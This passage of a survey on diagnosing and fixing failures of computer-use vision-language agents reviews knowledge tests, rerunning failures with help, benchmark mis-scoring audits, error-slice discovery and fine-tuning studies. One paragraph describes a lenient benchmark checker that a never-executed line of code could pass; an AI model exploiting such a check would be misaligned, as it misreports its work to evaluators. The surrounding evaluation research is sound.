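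The answer options also make the questions easier. On the interface questions, three models scored 79 to 85% with options but 47 to 57% when they had to answer in their own words. An agent doing a real task has no list of options, so the scores in the table probably overstate how much knowledge it can use.

Some questions test sight as well as knowledge. A red box marks where to look, but the model must still see whether the switch inside it is on. The strong models scored lowest on questions about exactly where an action took place, which often require telling apart nearby points on the screen. On another question, three models, including o3, answered that a user had removed the Freeform icon from the Mac's Dock, when the user had removed a different one. The researchers count this as a failure of procedure knowledge, but the models may have confused two icons.

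### Does this knowledge predict success?

There is little evidence that the questions predict success in real tasks. Shi and colleagues turned 39 of them into short tasks. For example, one question is whether search results are restricted to Japan, and the matching task is to restrict them, which takes one click. None of the five models tested completed a task after getting its question wrong, so the researchers conclude that missing knowledge guarantees failure.

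But the models also failed most of the tasks whose questions they got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao failed all 39 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 5.56% of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly, which must be either one of 18 or two of 36. A model that fails nearly every task will fail nearly all the tasks it lacks knowledge for, whether or not the missing knowledge is the cause. The researchers attribute many of the failures to imprecise clicks, so a repeat with models that click accurately would be a much better test.

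Their experiment with plans provides somewhat better evidence. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 24.8% of OSWorld tasks without help, 28.2% with plans written by people and 30.8% with plans written by o3. It also failed some tasks on every one of up to 32 attempts, but succeeded once it received the missing information. For example, it couldn't turn comma-separated text into a table until it was told to choose the comma as the separator.

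### Rerunning failures with help

Giving a model the missing information is also a general way to find out why it failed. A tester reruns failed tasks with a correct description of each screen, then with a manual for the program, then with both. If the model succeeds with the description, it probably misread the screen the first time, and if it succeeds with the manual, it probably lacked knowledge. The text reader in StarBench was a partial version of this test. Visual gain is measured the opposite way, by removing the picture.

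The numbers below are invented. They show what might happen to 100 failed tasks.

| Help needed for success | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Either the description or the manual | 20 |
| The description; the manual alone fails | 15 |
| The manual; the description alone fails | 20 |
| Both together | 10 |
| Neither helps | 35 |

In this example, given the description, the model completes 35 of the tasks it had previously failed. Given the manual, it completes 40, and given both, 65. Adding 35 and 40 overstates the number of failures caused by poor sight or missing knowledge, because the sum counts twice the 20 tasks that either aid fixes alone and leaves out the 10 that need both. The description is necessary in 25 of the 65 tasks and the manual in 30.

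Recoveries overlap because either kind of help can make up for the lack of the other. If a model mistakes an export icon for a print icon, either a description of the icon or a manual that lists Export as the third icon from the left can correct the mistake. The test can't assign a single cause to such a failure. Some of the 35 tasks that never recover may need a more precise click, and some may be impossible, so the test can't attribute all 35 failures to bad planning.

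Real results show the same overlap. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 information from the official tutorials for six scientific programs. The model completed 19.9% of 169 tasks without help, 32.4% with notes on concepts and controls, 41.1% with step-by-step procedures, and 48.2% with both. The separate gains add up to about 34 points, but the combined gain was 28.3. The procedures had been tested in the programs and included screenshots where available, so they may have helped the model recognize the screen as well as plan.

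Several pieces of information can also help more together than the sum of their separate effects. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can check images against facts about the world. Giving an agent three pieces of correct information one at a time raised its score by 5.2, 13.5 and 31.6 points, or about 50 in total. Giving it all three together raised its score by 56.4 points, presumably because some items needed more than one.

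### Controls for luck and extra hints

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second try without any help, so the tester also needs to rerun every task unchanged. Rerunning some of the original successes with help is just as important, because help can cause failures that a test rerunning only failed tasks would miss. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an agent that only had to convert a photograph to another format, but failed after a video about installing a plug-in led it to waste 13 steps trying to install software.

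A model that fails a task and then succeeds with the manual may have needed a plan rather than the manual's information. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repeated the same three clicks in a spreadsheet until it ran out of steps. It finished in five steps with a plan based on the manual, but it also finished in seven with a plan that another model wrote without the manual, so any sensible plan may have been enough.

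Descriptions can give away even more. An icon might be accurately described as "a box with an arrow pointing up". "The Share button" also reveals what the icon does, and "click here to send the file" reveals the plan. Accessibility trees often contain names like "Share", so a tester who uses a tree as the description will mistake some failures of knowledge for failures of sight.

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) selects training examples that a model gets wrong from the image but right from a caption. A language model wrote the questions and answers from those same captions, so the caption always contains the answer. This is a reasonable way to find useful training examples, but a tester who used it to diagnose failures would attribute too many of them to sight.

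Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took more care to avoid this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. Their puzzles require finding a rule that connects several images, so they had a model describe each image without seeing the others. The descriptions could mention colors and shapes but couldn't reveal the rule. On one set of grid puzzles, GPT-4o scored 8% with the images alone and 20% when its own descriptions were added.

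The researchers also read the model's reasoning on 50 of those puzzles and recorded the earliest mistake in each failure. With descriptions, perception failures fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. The model now failed at a later stage on some puzzles it had previously misread, so counting only recoveries would understate how many failures began with misreading. On a software screen, the equivalent precaution would be to have someone who doesn't know the task describe only the visible text, shapes, positions and states.

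Even a careful description leaves things out. *Position* (2025) argues that perception and reasoning can't be separated cleanly, because people reason while they look. Someone unsure of a needle's angle can look again, but not if all they have is a description that omits the angle.

No published study appears to have run the full test on unfamiliar software with a current flagship model. The closest is *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models directed a robot through 870 tasks in simulated households, such as finding and turning off a running tap. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.1% of the tasks and people completed 95.4%. Telling GPT-6 Astra the true state of every visible object raised its score by 2.1 points, while telling it whether its last action had worked raised it by 6.8. The other nine models also gained at least three times as much from learning the outcome of their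 last action. The researchers warn that these gains don't rank the underlying abilities, because the two kinds of information differ in how directly they help. Judging from pictures whether an action worked also requires sight.

### When the benchmark is wrong

None of these methods works if the agent didn't really fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7% of all runs), the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected its work. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken.

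| Benchmark | Failures checked | Checker wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery information. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still failed. AssistantBench uses the live web, where a search engine error and then a test to block bots stopped one agent.

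GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause. On those 104, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer, so 15.3% is a rough figure. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified eight wrongly rejected successes instead of 14.

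The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show whether benchmarks score agents too harshly overall. Benchmarks may also pass work that is wrong. *Veritas* (2026) examined the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam and confirmed that 27 either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. It found far more problems that made a checker too lenient than too strict. One checker looked for certain patterns in an analysis script, and a single line of code that never runs was enough to pass.

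### Labelling the true failures

Dong and colleagues also labelled the cause of each of the 122 genuine failures, choosing the earliest mistake that made the run fail. They attributed 48 to poor checking or ignored feedback, 43 to planning, and 17 to execution, of which only nine were grounding errors. The remaining 14 were ambiguous or didn't fit. The most common problem, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

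These numbers don't rule out poor sight as a common cause of failure, because the scheme has no separate category for misreading a screen, and an agent that keeps clicking may not have seen that nothing changed. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to the distinction needed here by separating misunderstanding the screen from bad planning, not knowing about a hidden operation, and missing the intended target. But it identifies the intended target from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model chose its click.

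The choice of categories can reverse the ranking. Stopping too early counts as a checking failure in the audit but as a planning failure in AnyAppBench and *OSReward* (2026). Moving the audit's eight early stops to planning would put planning ahead of checking, 51 to 40.

Results also depend on the agents and tasks. In *ElderBench* (2026), people traced only two of a phone agent's 63 failures to visual or action errors, while *NaturalGAIA* (2025) found that errors in operating the interface were the most common kind. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) classified 3,037 failures on deliberately altered browser tasks, and its results suggest one reason for such differences. Agents that read a page's text failed mostly because of false beliefs (75% of failures), often that the task was done. Agents that used only the screen failed mostly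 at carrying out the necessary actions (57%). An audit that included many text-reading agents would therefore tend to find fewer problems with operating the screen.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | Whether a model can give a fact about an interface when asked | Whether it would use that fact during a task |
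| Substitution | Whether a particular kind of help is enough to rescue a task | Which part of the help mattered, if it supplied several things |
| Labelling by a judge | Where a run first went visibly wrong | Why it went wrong, especially if the judge sees only the actions and screenshots |

Substitution provides the strongest evidence about causes because it changes the information available to the model and measures the effect. It also takes the most work because it requires a correct description of every screen the agent might reach. Labelling is more practical for thousands of runs, but judges often disagree about causes. In the audit, agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine and only 0.41 on its cause.

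A tester could combine the methods by labelling all the failures, then rerunning a sample from each category with help. If a plain description of the screen fixes most of the "planning" failures, the label is misleading. The tester could also ask the agent separate questions at the point of failure, such as what the button it just pressed was for.

Testers could also check a judge against failures whose cause they already know. They could blur a label that an agent had read correctly, or rename a menu command so its purpose is unclear, and keep the runs that now fail. If the judge attributes most of the blurred-label failures to planning, testers have little reason to trust its other diagnoses.

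## Finding the gaps in training images

If a model keeps misreading certain screens, its developers may want to train it on more screens like them, but first they have to work out what those screens have in common. They can count how often each kind of thing appears in the training data, or look for a pattern in the model's errors.

### Counting what the training data contains

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", from 27 standard tests. They searched for these concepts in five public collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million. They counted an image for a concept only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the image. Checking both mattered because in 5 to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection,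 the caption and the image had no concept in common.

They then compared the counts with the results of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators. Performance on a concept that appears n times was roughly a + b·log₁₀(n), so each further gain of b points takes ten times as many images. If going from 100 to 1,000 images of a gauge added eight points (an invented figure), the next eight would take another 9,000 images.

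Over two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the collections. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for more capable models.

This correlation doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors, because rare things may also be harder to recognize. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes. But the same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million generated images with a very different mix of concepts, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also found that accuracy rose with frequency, but some common classes still scored low.

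### Common objects in rare combinations

Later studies looked at combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on photographs whose objects had never appeared together in its training data, according to the same kind of double count. When CLIP searched for the photograph that fit a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts. For objects with counts of 1,000,000 and 100, that mean is only 10,000, so one rare object lowers the prediction a lot.

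Qu and Xie (2025) reported a less reassuring result in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They generated 200,000 images, each pairing an object that CLIP had to name with a second object, and ranked the pairs by pointwise mutual information, the measure behind OODBench's scores. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the least usual pairs than on the 5% with the most usual. The gap was 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs.

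The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right match was among the top ten, which is easier than naming an object outright. Their count of object combinations in the training images also missed background objects that the captions left out, so some of the "new" combinations had probably appeared in training.

Qu and Xie found a similar effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on CLIP. They trained the image encoder for one version on LAION-400M, a public collection, and counted how often each combination appeared there. This version's accuracy was 15 points lower for the rarest combinations, both on open-ended questions about photographs and on questions about text in images. The standard version uses an encoder that OpenAI trained on undisclosed images, but the LAION counts predicted its errors almost as well,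 with gaps of 13 and 10 points. Collections taken from the web resemble one another, so counts from a public collection can sometimes be used when the training images are undisclosed.

### Why counting fails for screens

A count from public data is a reasonable substitute only if the model's undisclosed training data come from similar sources. Developers also train models on their own screenshots and recordings, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, and a count of web captions doesn't cover those.

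*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses an even less direct substitute for counting training images, the frequency of each emotion's name in Google Books. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognized emotions with more common names better. The correlation was statistically significant, but a word count doesn't show how many pictures of an emotion a model has seen. Emotions with common names may also have more obvious expressions.

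Counting also requires a name to search for. Wiedemer and colleagues had to limit their analysis to tangible objects because even actions and visual styles are hard to label reliably in images. A dialog box with its Save button in the top left corner and two unlabeled icons in place of a title has no name, so captions are unlikely to mention it and an image-tagging model has no label for it.

A developer with access to the training data could instead count properties that software can measure, such as the position and size of each target. Outsiders can only look for the effects of a gap. In ScreenHaystack, Li and colleagues couldn't see where targets appeared in the models' training data, so they mapped where the models failed. On unaltered screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, five models scored 11.3 points lower on average when the target was in the weakest fifth of positions on that model's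 map. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference remained when the researchers compared targets within the same type of element, platform and field of software. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B also had a weak band near the middle of the screen, and its accuracy fell below 80% in 46% of positions, compared with 8% for the smaller model.

### Grouping errors into slices

An error slice is a describable group of inputs on which a model fails more often than it does overall. ScreenHaystack looked for slices defined by position, which its designers had chosen in advance. Slice discovery looks for groups that nobody has specified:

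1. Run the model on inputs with known answers and mark each result as right or wrong.
2. Convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs.
3. Group inputs that have similar content and similar errors.
4. Describe each group in words, such as "dark screens with very small text".
5. Collect fresh inputs that fit the description and check whether the model fails on those too.

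Earlier methods, such as GEORGE (2020), could group errors but left people to work out what the members of each group had in common. Without a description, a developer wouldn't know what new images to collect, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, which also describes the groups automatically. It uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, as Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain in *CB-SLICE* (2026). Domino groups images by content and by the mistakes the model made, then finds text whose embedding is close to the group's. Later researchers built on this approach and often compare their methods with it.

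A description can fit the images in a slice but be wrong about where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with 15 participants, people could find descriptions that matched most of the images in a slice, but the model didn't do badly on all images that fit those descriptions. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same slice. The last step therefore needs fresh examples.

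### How chance can create a slice

Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test screens right, and 50 of the screens use a right-to-left layout, as Arabic software does.

| Screens | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left layout | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| All others | 950 | 170 | 82% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |

The slice makes up 5% of the data but contains 15% of the errors. Raising accuracy on the slice to 80% would raise the overall score by only two points, so a developer watching only that score could easily overlook the problem.

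Suppose the model has no special weakness, and someone divides the 1,000 screens at random into 20 groups of 50. Each group has about a 6% chance of scoring 70% or less, so about one of the 20 will. A developer who examined only the worst group would find a "slice" whose low score was due to chance, and could probably still think of a description for it.

Slice discovery uses the model's errors to form groups, which lowers the accuracy of some groups by design. The usual calculation assumes random groups, so it overstates the certainty of the result. For the right-to-left slice, it gives a chance of less than one in a billion that a random group would fall to 40% accuracy. Testing on 50 new screens would expose most false slices, since a false slice has only a 6% chance of scoring that badly again. With 200 new screens, the chance is below one in a thousand.

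### Image regions and internal concepts

Grouping whole images works poorly when each contains many objects, because a model may find nine cars and miss one bicycle in the same image. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead ties each failure to a region of the image. A language model uses general knowledge and captions of regions in the dataset to describe possible weaknesses, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well each region fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the rating rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

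The researchers tested GH-ESD on errors that four object detectors had made on about 12,000 photographs. Three experts had already defined the slices. On average, 73% of the ten regions that GH-ESD ranked highest for each slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best rival, HiBug2. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the experts' slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags covered 71%.

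This test was easier than real debugging because Zhang and colleagues corrected every error outside the experts' slices, which removed the stray errors that can form false groups. Their check also searches for the steepest trend in any stretch of the ratings, and will sometimes find one by chance. But a version with a standard correlation test did about as well, and its results held up after a correction for testing many descriptions.

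CB-SLICE looks inside the tested model for the cause of its errors. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then choose a category from those predictions alone. Konforti and colleagues find the concepts that would change the model's answer most if altered, then group the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.

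One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains land birds photographed against water, a known cause of errors. The model classified about 80% of these correctly, so the background alone couldn't explain the errors. CB-SLICE traced one group of errors to the model wrongly predicting "medium size", a feature of water birds in about 94% of cases. In other groups, the model predicted every concept correctly but the combination was rare in the training data, so a developer can see what data to add.

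CB-SLICE groups only errors, so a large group may just reflect a common type of input. If half of all screens are web pages, about half the errors will be on web pages even if the model handles them as well as other screens. A developer would still need to compare error rates. The method also needs labels for every concept and a model of this special design, so it can't be used directly on an ordinary vision-language model.

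Both papers compare their methods with Domino by measuring the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to that slice. The ranges for CB-SLICE cover two ways of training the model.

| Dataset | Domino | GH-ESD | Domino, in the CB-SLICE tests | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 62–72% | 78–83% |
| CelebA (faces) | 90% | 100% | 63–64% | 84–92% |

Domino's scores differ greatly between the papers, partly because the tests differ. For CelebA, the model being studied identifies blond hair in one paper and sex in the other. The new methods did at least as well as Domino within each comparison, but these figures are not a sound basis for comparing GH-ESD with CB-SLICE.

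### Fewer labels and new test images

Checking whether errors belong to the same group, or slice, takes a lot of human work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by using a program to choose which examples a person should label next, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. The researchers tested this on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. For one slice, 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify members with 85.8% accuracy. This was the best result among several setups and took careful tuning. Accuracy can be misleading for a small slice, because labeling every example "not in the slice" would also score well.

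None of these methods can find a weakness that the test images don't cover. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates new tests for image generators. It combines 758 things, such as a dog, with up to two of 437 attributes, such as a color or an action. The generator draws each combination 25 times, and a vision-language model judges the pictures. A combination with a success rate below 80% counts as a failing slice. If "dog" fails, the search skips "jumping dog" and every other combination that includes "dog".

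The search found 247,430 slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (56% of the combinations tested) and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo (42%). SDXL Turbo, the stronger model, has more slices because the search skipped fewer of its combinations. Some slices may be the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with people on only about 84% of attributes. If every disagreement were a good picture marked as bad, a perfect generator would score 84% on attributes, barely above the cutoff.

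Chen and colleagues also compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sample of one million items from its training data. The concepts it drew badly tended to be rarer in the sample, as expected from the concept counts. But it also failed on some fairly common concepts, such as badminton, so adding more images may not fix every failure.

### Which methods apply to vision-language models

The studies above applied all five methods to other kinds of system, though two of the methods use a vision-language model as a tool.

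| Method | Systems tested | Use of a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Image classifiers, in the comparisons above | None, though CLIP provides the embeddings |
| GH-ESD | Object detectors, a segmentation model and image classifiers | Rates image regions |
| CB-SLICE | Concept bottleneck classifiers | None |
| Active slice discovery | Text representations from Llama 3.1 8B | None |
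| FailureAtlas | Image generators | Judges the pictures |

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model to write questions about 1,000 photographs that another model would answer incorrectly. The reward also favored variety. Without the reward for variety, the questioner kept asking "How many...?" and its success rate rose from 48% to 67%. A search can therefore produce a higher rate of wrong answers while finding fewer kinds of weakness.

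The researchers then sorted the questions by the skills they required. On questions that involved recognizing a user interface, Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 57% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 61% and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 24%. The questions were designed to be hard, and the interfaces appeared in everyday photographs rather than screenshots. The figures need confirmation because the paper also lists this skill among those its trained questioners missed, which contradicts these results.

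Very little work has applied slice discovery to screenshots. No published study appears to have carried out all five steps on them, or to have used these methods on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Several studies group agents' failures by type of mistake, but a developer can't tell from those groups which screens to add to an agent's training data. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) sorts the failures of phone agents into 18 clusters, the largest of which contains runs that repeated one action until they ran out of steps. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) attributes 61% of 80 failed GPT-5.4 runs to errors in carrying out the workflow and 39% to errors in navigating the interface. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) sorts errors into 11 types.

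Adapting slice discovery to screens looks feasible, since GH-ESD already works with image regions and a button can be treated as one. A program like the one behind GUI-Perturbed could produce new screens to test each description. CLIP embeddings may be the weakest part, because CLIP is trained on captions, which seldom mention individual buttons. Software can measure a target's size, position, colors and type of control, so grouping screens by those properties is probably a better place to start.

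## Covering the gaps with new data, training and instructions

If a developer finds that a model fails on screens zoomed out to 70%, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. The model may then learn to find controls at any size, or it may only get used to screens at 70%. To find out which happened, the developer can test it at 60%, or in a program it wasn't trained on, because it could pass more tests at 70% either way.

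### New instructions for existing screens

People can label screenshots by hand, but this is slow, so researchers often generate training examples automatically. Microsoft Research's *UI-E2I-Synth* describes a method with three stages:

1. A program collects screenshots of web pages, Windows applications and Android apps, along with the data that the software supplies about each screen. It lists every element's type, text and position.
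2. GPT-4o writes several descriptions of each element. Some are explicit, such as "the blue Submit button in the top-right corner", and others are implicit, such as "the button next to the username".
3. GPT-4o combines the descriptions with actions to make complete instructions, such as "Click Send".

The correct position comes from the software's own data, so a mistake by GPT-4o can produce an odd instruction but not a misplaced target. Relying on this data limits the method to software that supplies it, which rules out most games and remote desktops. The method also uses existing screens, so it adds new ways of wording requests and more examples of rare elements but doesn't show the model new layouts.

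The researchers trained two models on almost 10 million of these instructions. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, performed well on several benchmarks with 72% of the training data that comparable models needed. The gains were clearest for implicit instructions, small elements, icons and text fields.

Some of this improvement may be less general than it looks. Microsoft Research built one of the benchmarks, UI-I2E-Bench, with the same method, so its instructions would be phrased like the GPT-4o text the models were trained on. Good results on other benchmarks reduce this concern. The models also process images in more detail than some competing models, which could account for part of the gain on small elements.

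### Light fine-tuning on altered screens

The program behind GUI-Perturbed changes both screens and instructions, so it can produce training examples that look new. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages would make the model less sensitive to zoom, restyling and small text.

Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. These weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 64,000. Across the whole model, Wang and colleagues trained roughly 3 million parameters, equal to 0.042% of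 the original model's roughly 7 billion.

The altered screens came from a separate set of Mind2Web pages. The smaller training sets had 6,500 examples and the largest had 24,935. For comparison, the researchers trained the model on 25,000 ordinary examples from five public datasets. The table shows average hit rates on the original test pages and how many percentage points they fell when the pages were zoomed out to 70%.

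| Training examples | Hit rate, original pages | Drop from zoom, direct instructions | Drop from zoom, relational instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500, all three alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 altered, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 altered, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 ordinary | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training made the model noticeably less sensitive to zoom, including training on 6,500 examples that contained only zoomed pages and pages with smaller text.

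For most of these versions, it is less clear whether the training did harm. Each hit rate on the original pages covers 1,560 answers, so a fall from 63.3% to 62.9% is about six more misses. The untrained model's score varied by nearly as much between runs. Only the version that went through the large set three times clearly got worse. Its hit rate on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, and it lost about 6 points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2.

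Wang and colleagues conclude that more data increases the damage, but a single pass through 25,000 altered screens did almost no harm on average, so repeated passes may have mattered more than the number of screens. They also report that training on altered pages caused larger drops on the kinds of alteration used in that training. The averages don't show this clearly, because the drop from zoom was about the same after training on ordinary screens.

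### Why the result doesn't rule out fuller training

Wang and colleagues claim only that this training recipe didn't fix these weaknesses, not that no training could. Three million parameters may be too few to change how a model handles size and position. The training set of 25,000 examples was also tiny compared with what the model had already seen. It was about 0.14% of the size of the 18.4 million labeled elements used in the published recipe for the original UI-TARS.

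The mix of examples was not ideal either. Five-eighths of the large set were restyled pages, although restyling had barely lowered the model's hit rate, and only an eighth were zoomed pages. Another model, Holo2-30B, filtered the examples and may have removed some of the hardest screens.

The way supervised fine-tuning scores answers could also be a problem, because the score is only loosely connected to whether the click works. Suppose a button stretches from 600 to 680 pixels across the screen and the training example gives its center, 640. A model that writes 655 would hit the button, but training counts the answer as wrong. If it writes 540, it gets two of the three digits right but misses the button by 60 pixels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why supervised training improves models' ability to match names more than their understanding of positions, but their experiments don't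 isolate the cause.

A fairer test would be to train all of the model's weights, or at least much larger adapters, on a dataset with many zoom levels, and then evaluate the model at a zoom level left out of training.

### Clocks that look different from the training examples

Clock reading is easier to study in this way because a program can draw any time on any face. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4o on generated clocks. The model had consistently misread these clocks, but after fine-tuning it correctly read most new times on the same kind of clock.

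GPT-4.1 could already read these clocks fairly well, so the researchers altered them. They distorted some faces, like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and gave others thinner hands with arrowheads. They tested GPT-4.1 on 150 random times for each kind of clock before and after fine-tuning.

| Kind of clock | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
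| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 85% |
| Bent face | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes | 22% |

Fine-tuning helped most with the clocks that GPT-4.1 could already read. Fu and colleagues see this as a failure to generalize from one kind of clock to another. However, they write that the training examples came from "each of the datasets", which suggests that GPT-4.1 was trained on 300 clocks of each kind. If so, the experiment shows that a few hundred examples of thin-handed clocks were not enough to fix its errors on them, but it doesn't test how the model handles unfamiliar faces.

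Most of the remaining error came from mixing up the hands. This happened in 45 of the 144 thin-handed clocks where the researchers could tell what had gone wrong, and even after training, the average error for those 45 was more than two hours. When a clock had only an hour hand, the hand's shape made little difference to how well GPT-4.1 read its angle (the average error was 8.1 degrees with the altered hand and 6.5 with the normal one). The model had apparently relied on thickness to tell the hour hand from the minute hand.

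### From drawn clocks to photographs

In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated training and test data more cleanly. They collected 12,483 photographs and film frames of clocks, using 7,236 for training and 5,247 for testing. No source supplied images for both sets. Two of the sources, Visual Genome and COCO, share many photographs, so the researchers removed the duplicates they found. A famous tower clock could still appear in both sets in different photographs.

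They also trained two of the models only on clocks drawn by a program. The table shows how often each model got the hour right and came within two minutes of the correct minute.

| Model | Before training | Trained on drawn clocks | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.4% | 22.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.1% | Not reported | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0% | 16.1% | 20.3% |

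The middle column is the best evidence in either study that models can generalize beyond their training examples. Llama was trained only on flat, computer-drawn faces, yet it went from reading almost no clocks in photographs to reading more than a fifth. Training on photographs was about twice as useful for Llama, and realistic generated images were not a good substitute. When the researchers used an image generator to make the drawn clocks lifelike, Qwen's accuracy was slightly lower (14.8%) than with the plain drawings. Choi and colleagues suspect that the generator shifted the hands slightly, so that some images no longer matched their labels.

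More drawings helped only up to a point. Qwen scored 7.1% after training on 12,000 drawn clocks, 17.6% after 100,000 and 18.3% after a million. At least the last figure uses a more lenient scoring rule that also accepts answers with the two hands swapped. It matches the lenient score of the model in the table, so that model probably trained on the million drawings. If so, 7,236 photographs helped Qwen more than a million drawings did.

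Choi and colleagues then added a second stage of training to reduce errors from confusing the hour and minute hands. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one more likely. For a clock at 3:30, the better answer is 3:30 and the worse one can be 6:18, the time someone would read if they confused the hands. The minute hand points at 6, and the hour hand points halfway between 3 and 4, which would be about 18 minutes if it were the minute hand. The second stage added 0.4 points for Llama, 1.1 for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen.

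The results for different clock faces are harder to interpret. After both stages, Llama read 48.2% of clocks with Arabic numerals and 46.8% of those with Roman numerals, but only 36.2% of those with no numerals. About a quarter of the training images had no numerals, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain the whole difference. The model may use the numerals as reference points, or clocks without them may be harder in other ways. Wristwatches, for example, were the hardest type, at 28.0%. Mirrored clocks are the closest to a design missing from training, with only 18 in the whole collection. Llama read 23.1% of those in the test set, but there were only about a dozen, so this figure is very uncertain.

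These models changed far more than UI-TARS-1.5 did in the GUI-Perturbed experiments. Choi and colleagues used rank-64 adapters in Llama's vision encoder as well as its language model, and trained about 2% of the parameters, close to 50 times the share in GUI-Perturbed. But the models also started near zero on a skill they had hardly learned, whereas UI-TARS-1.5 could already hit most targets named in an instruction. Comparing adapter sizes on the same task would show how much size matters.

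### Rewarding clicks that work

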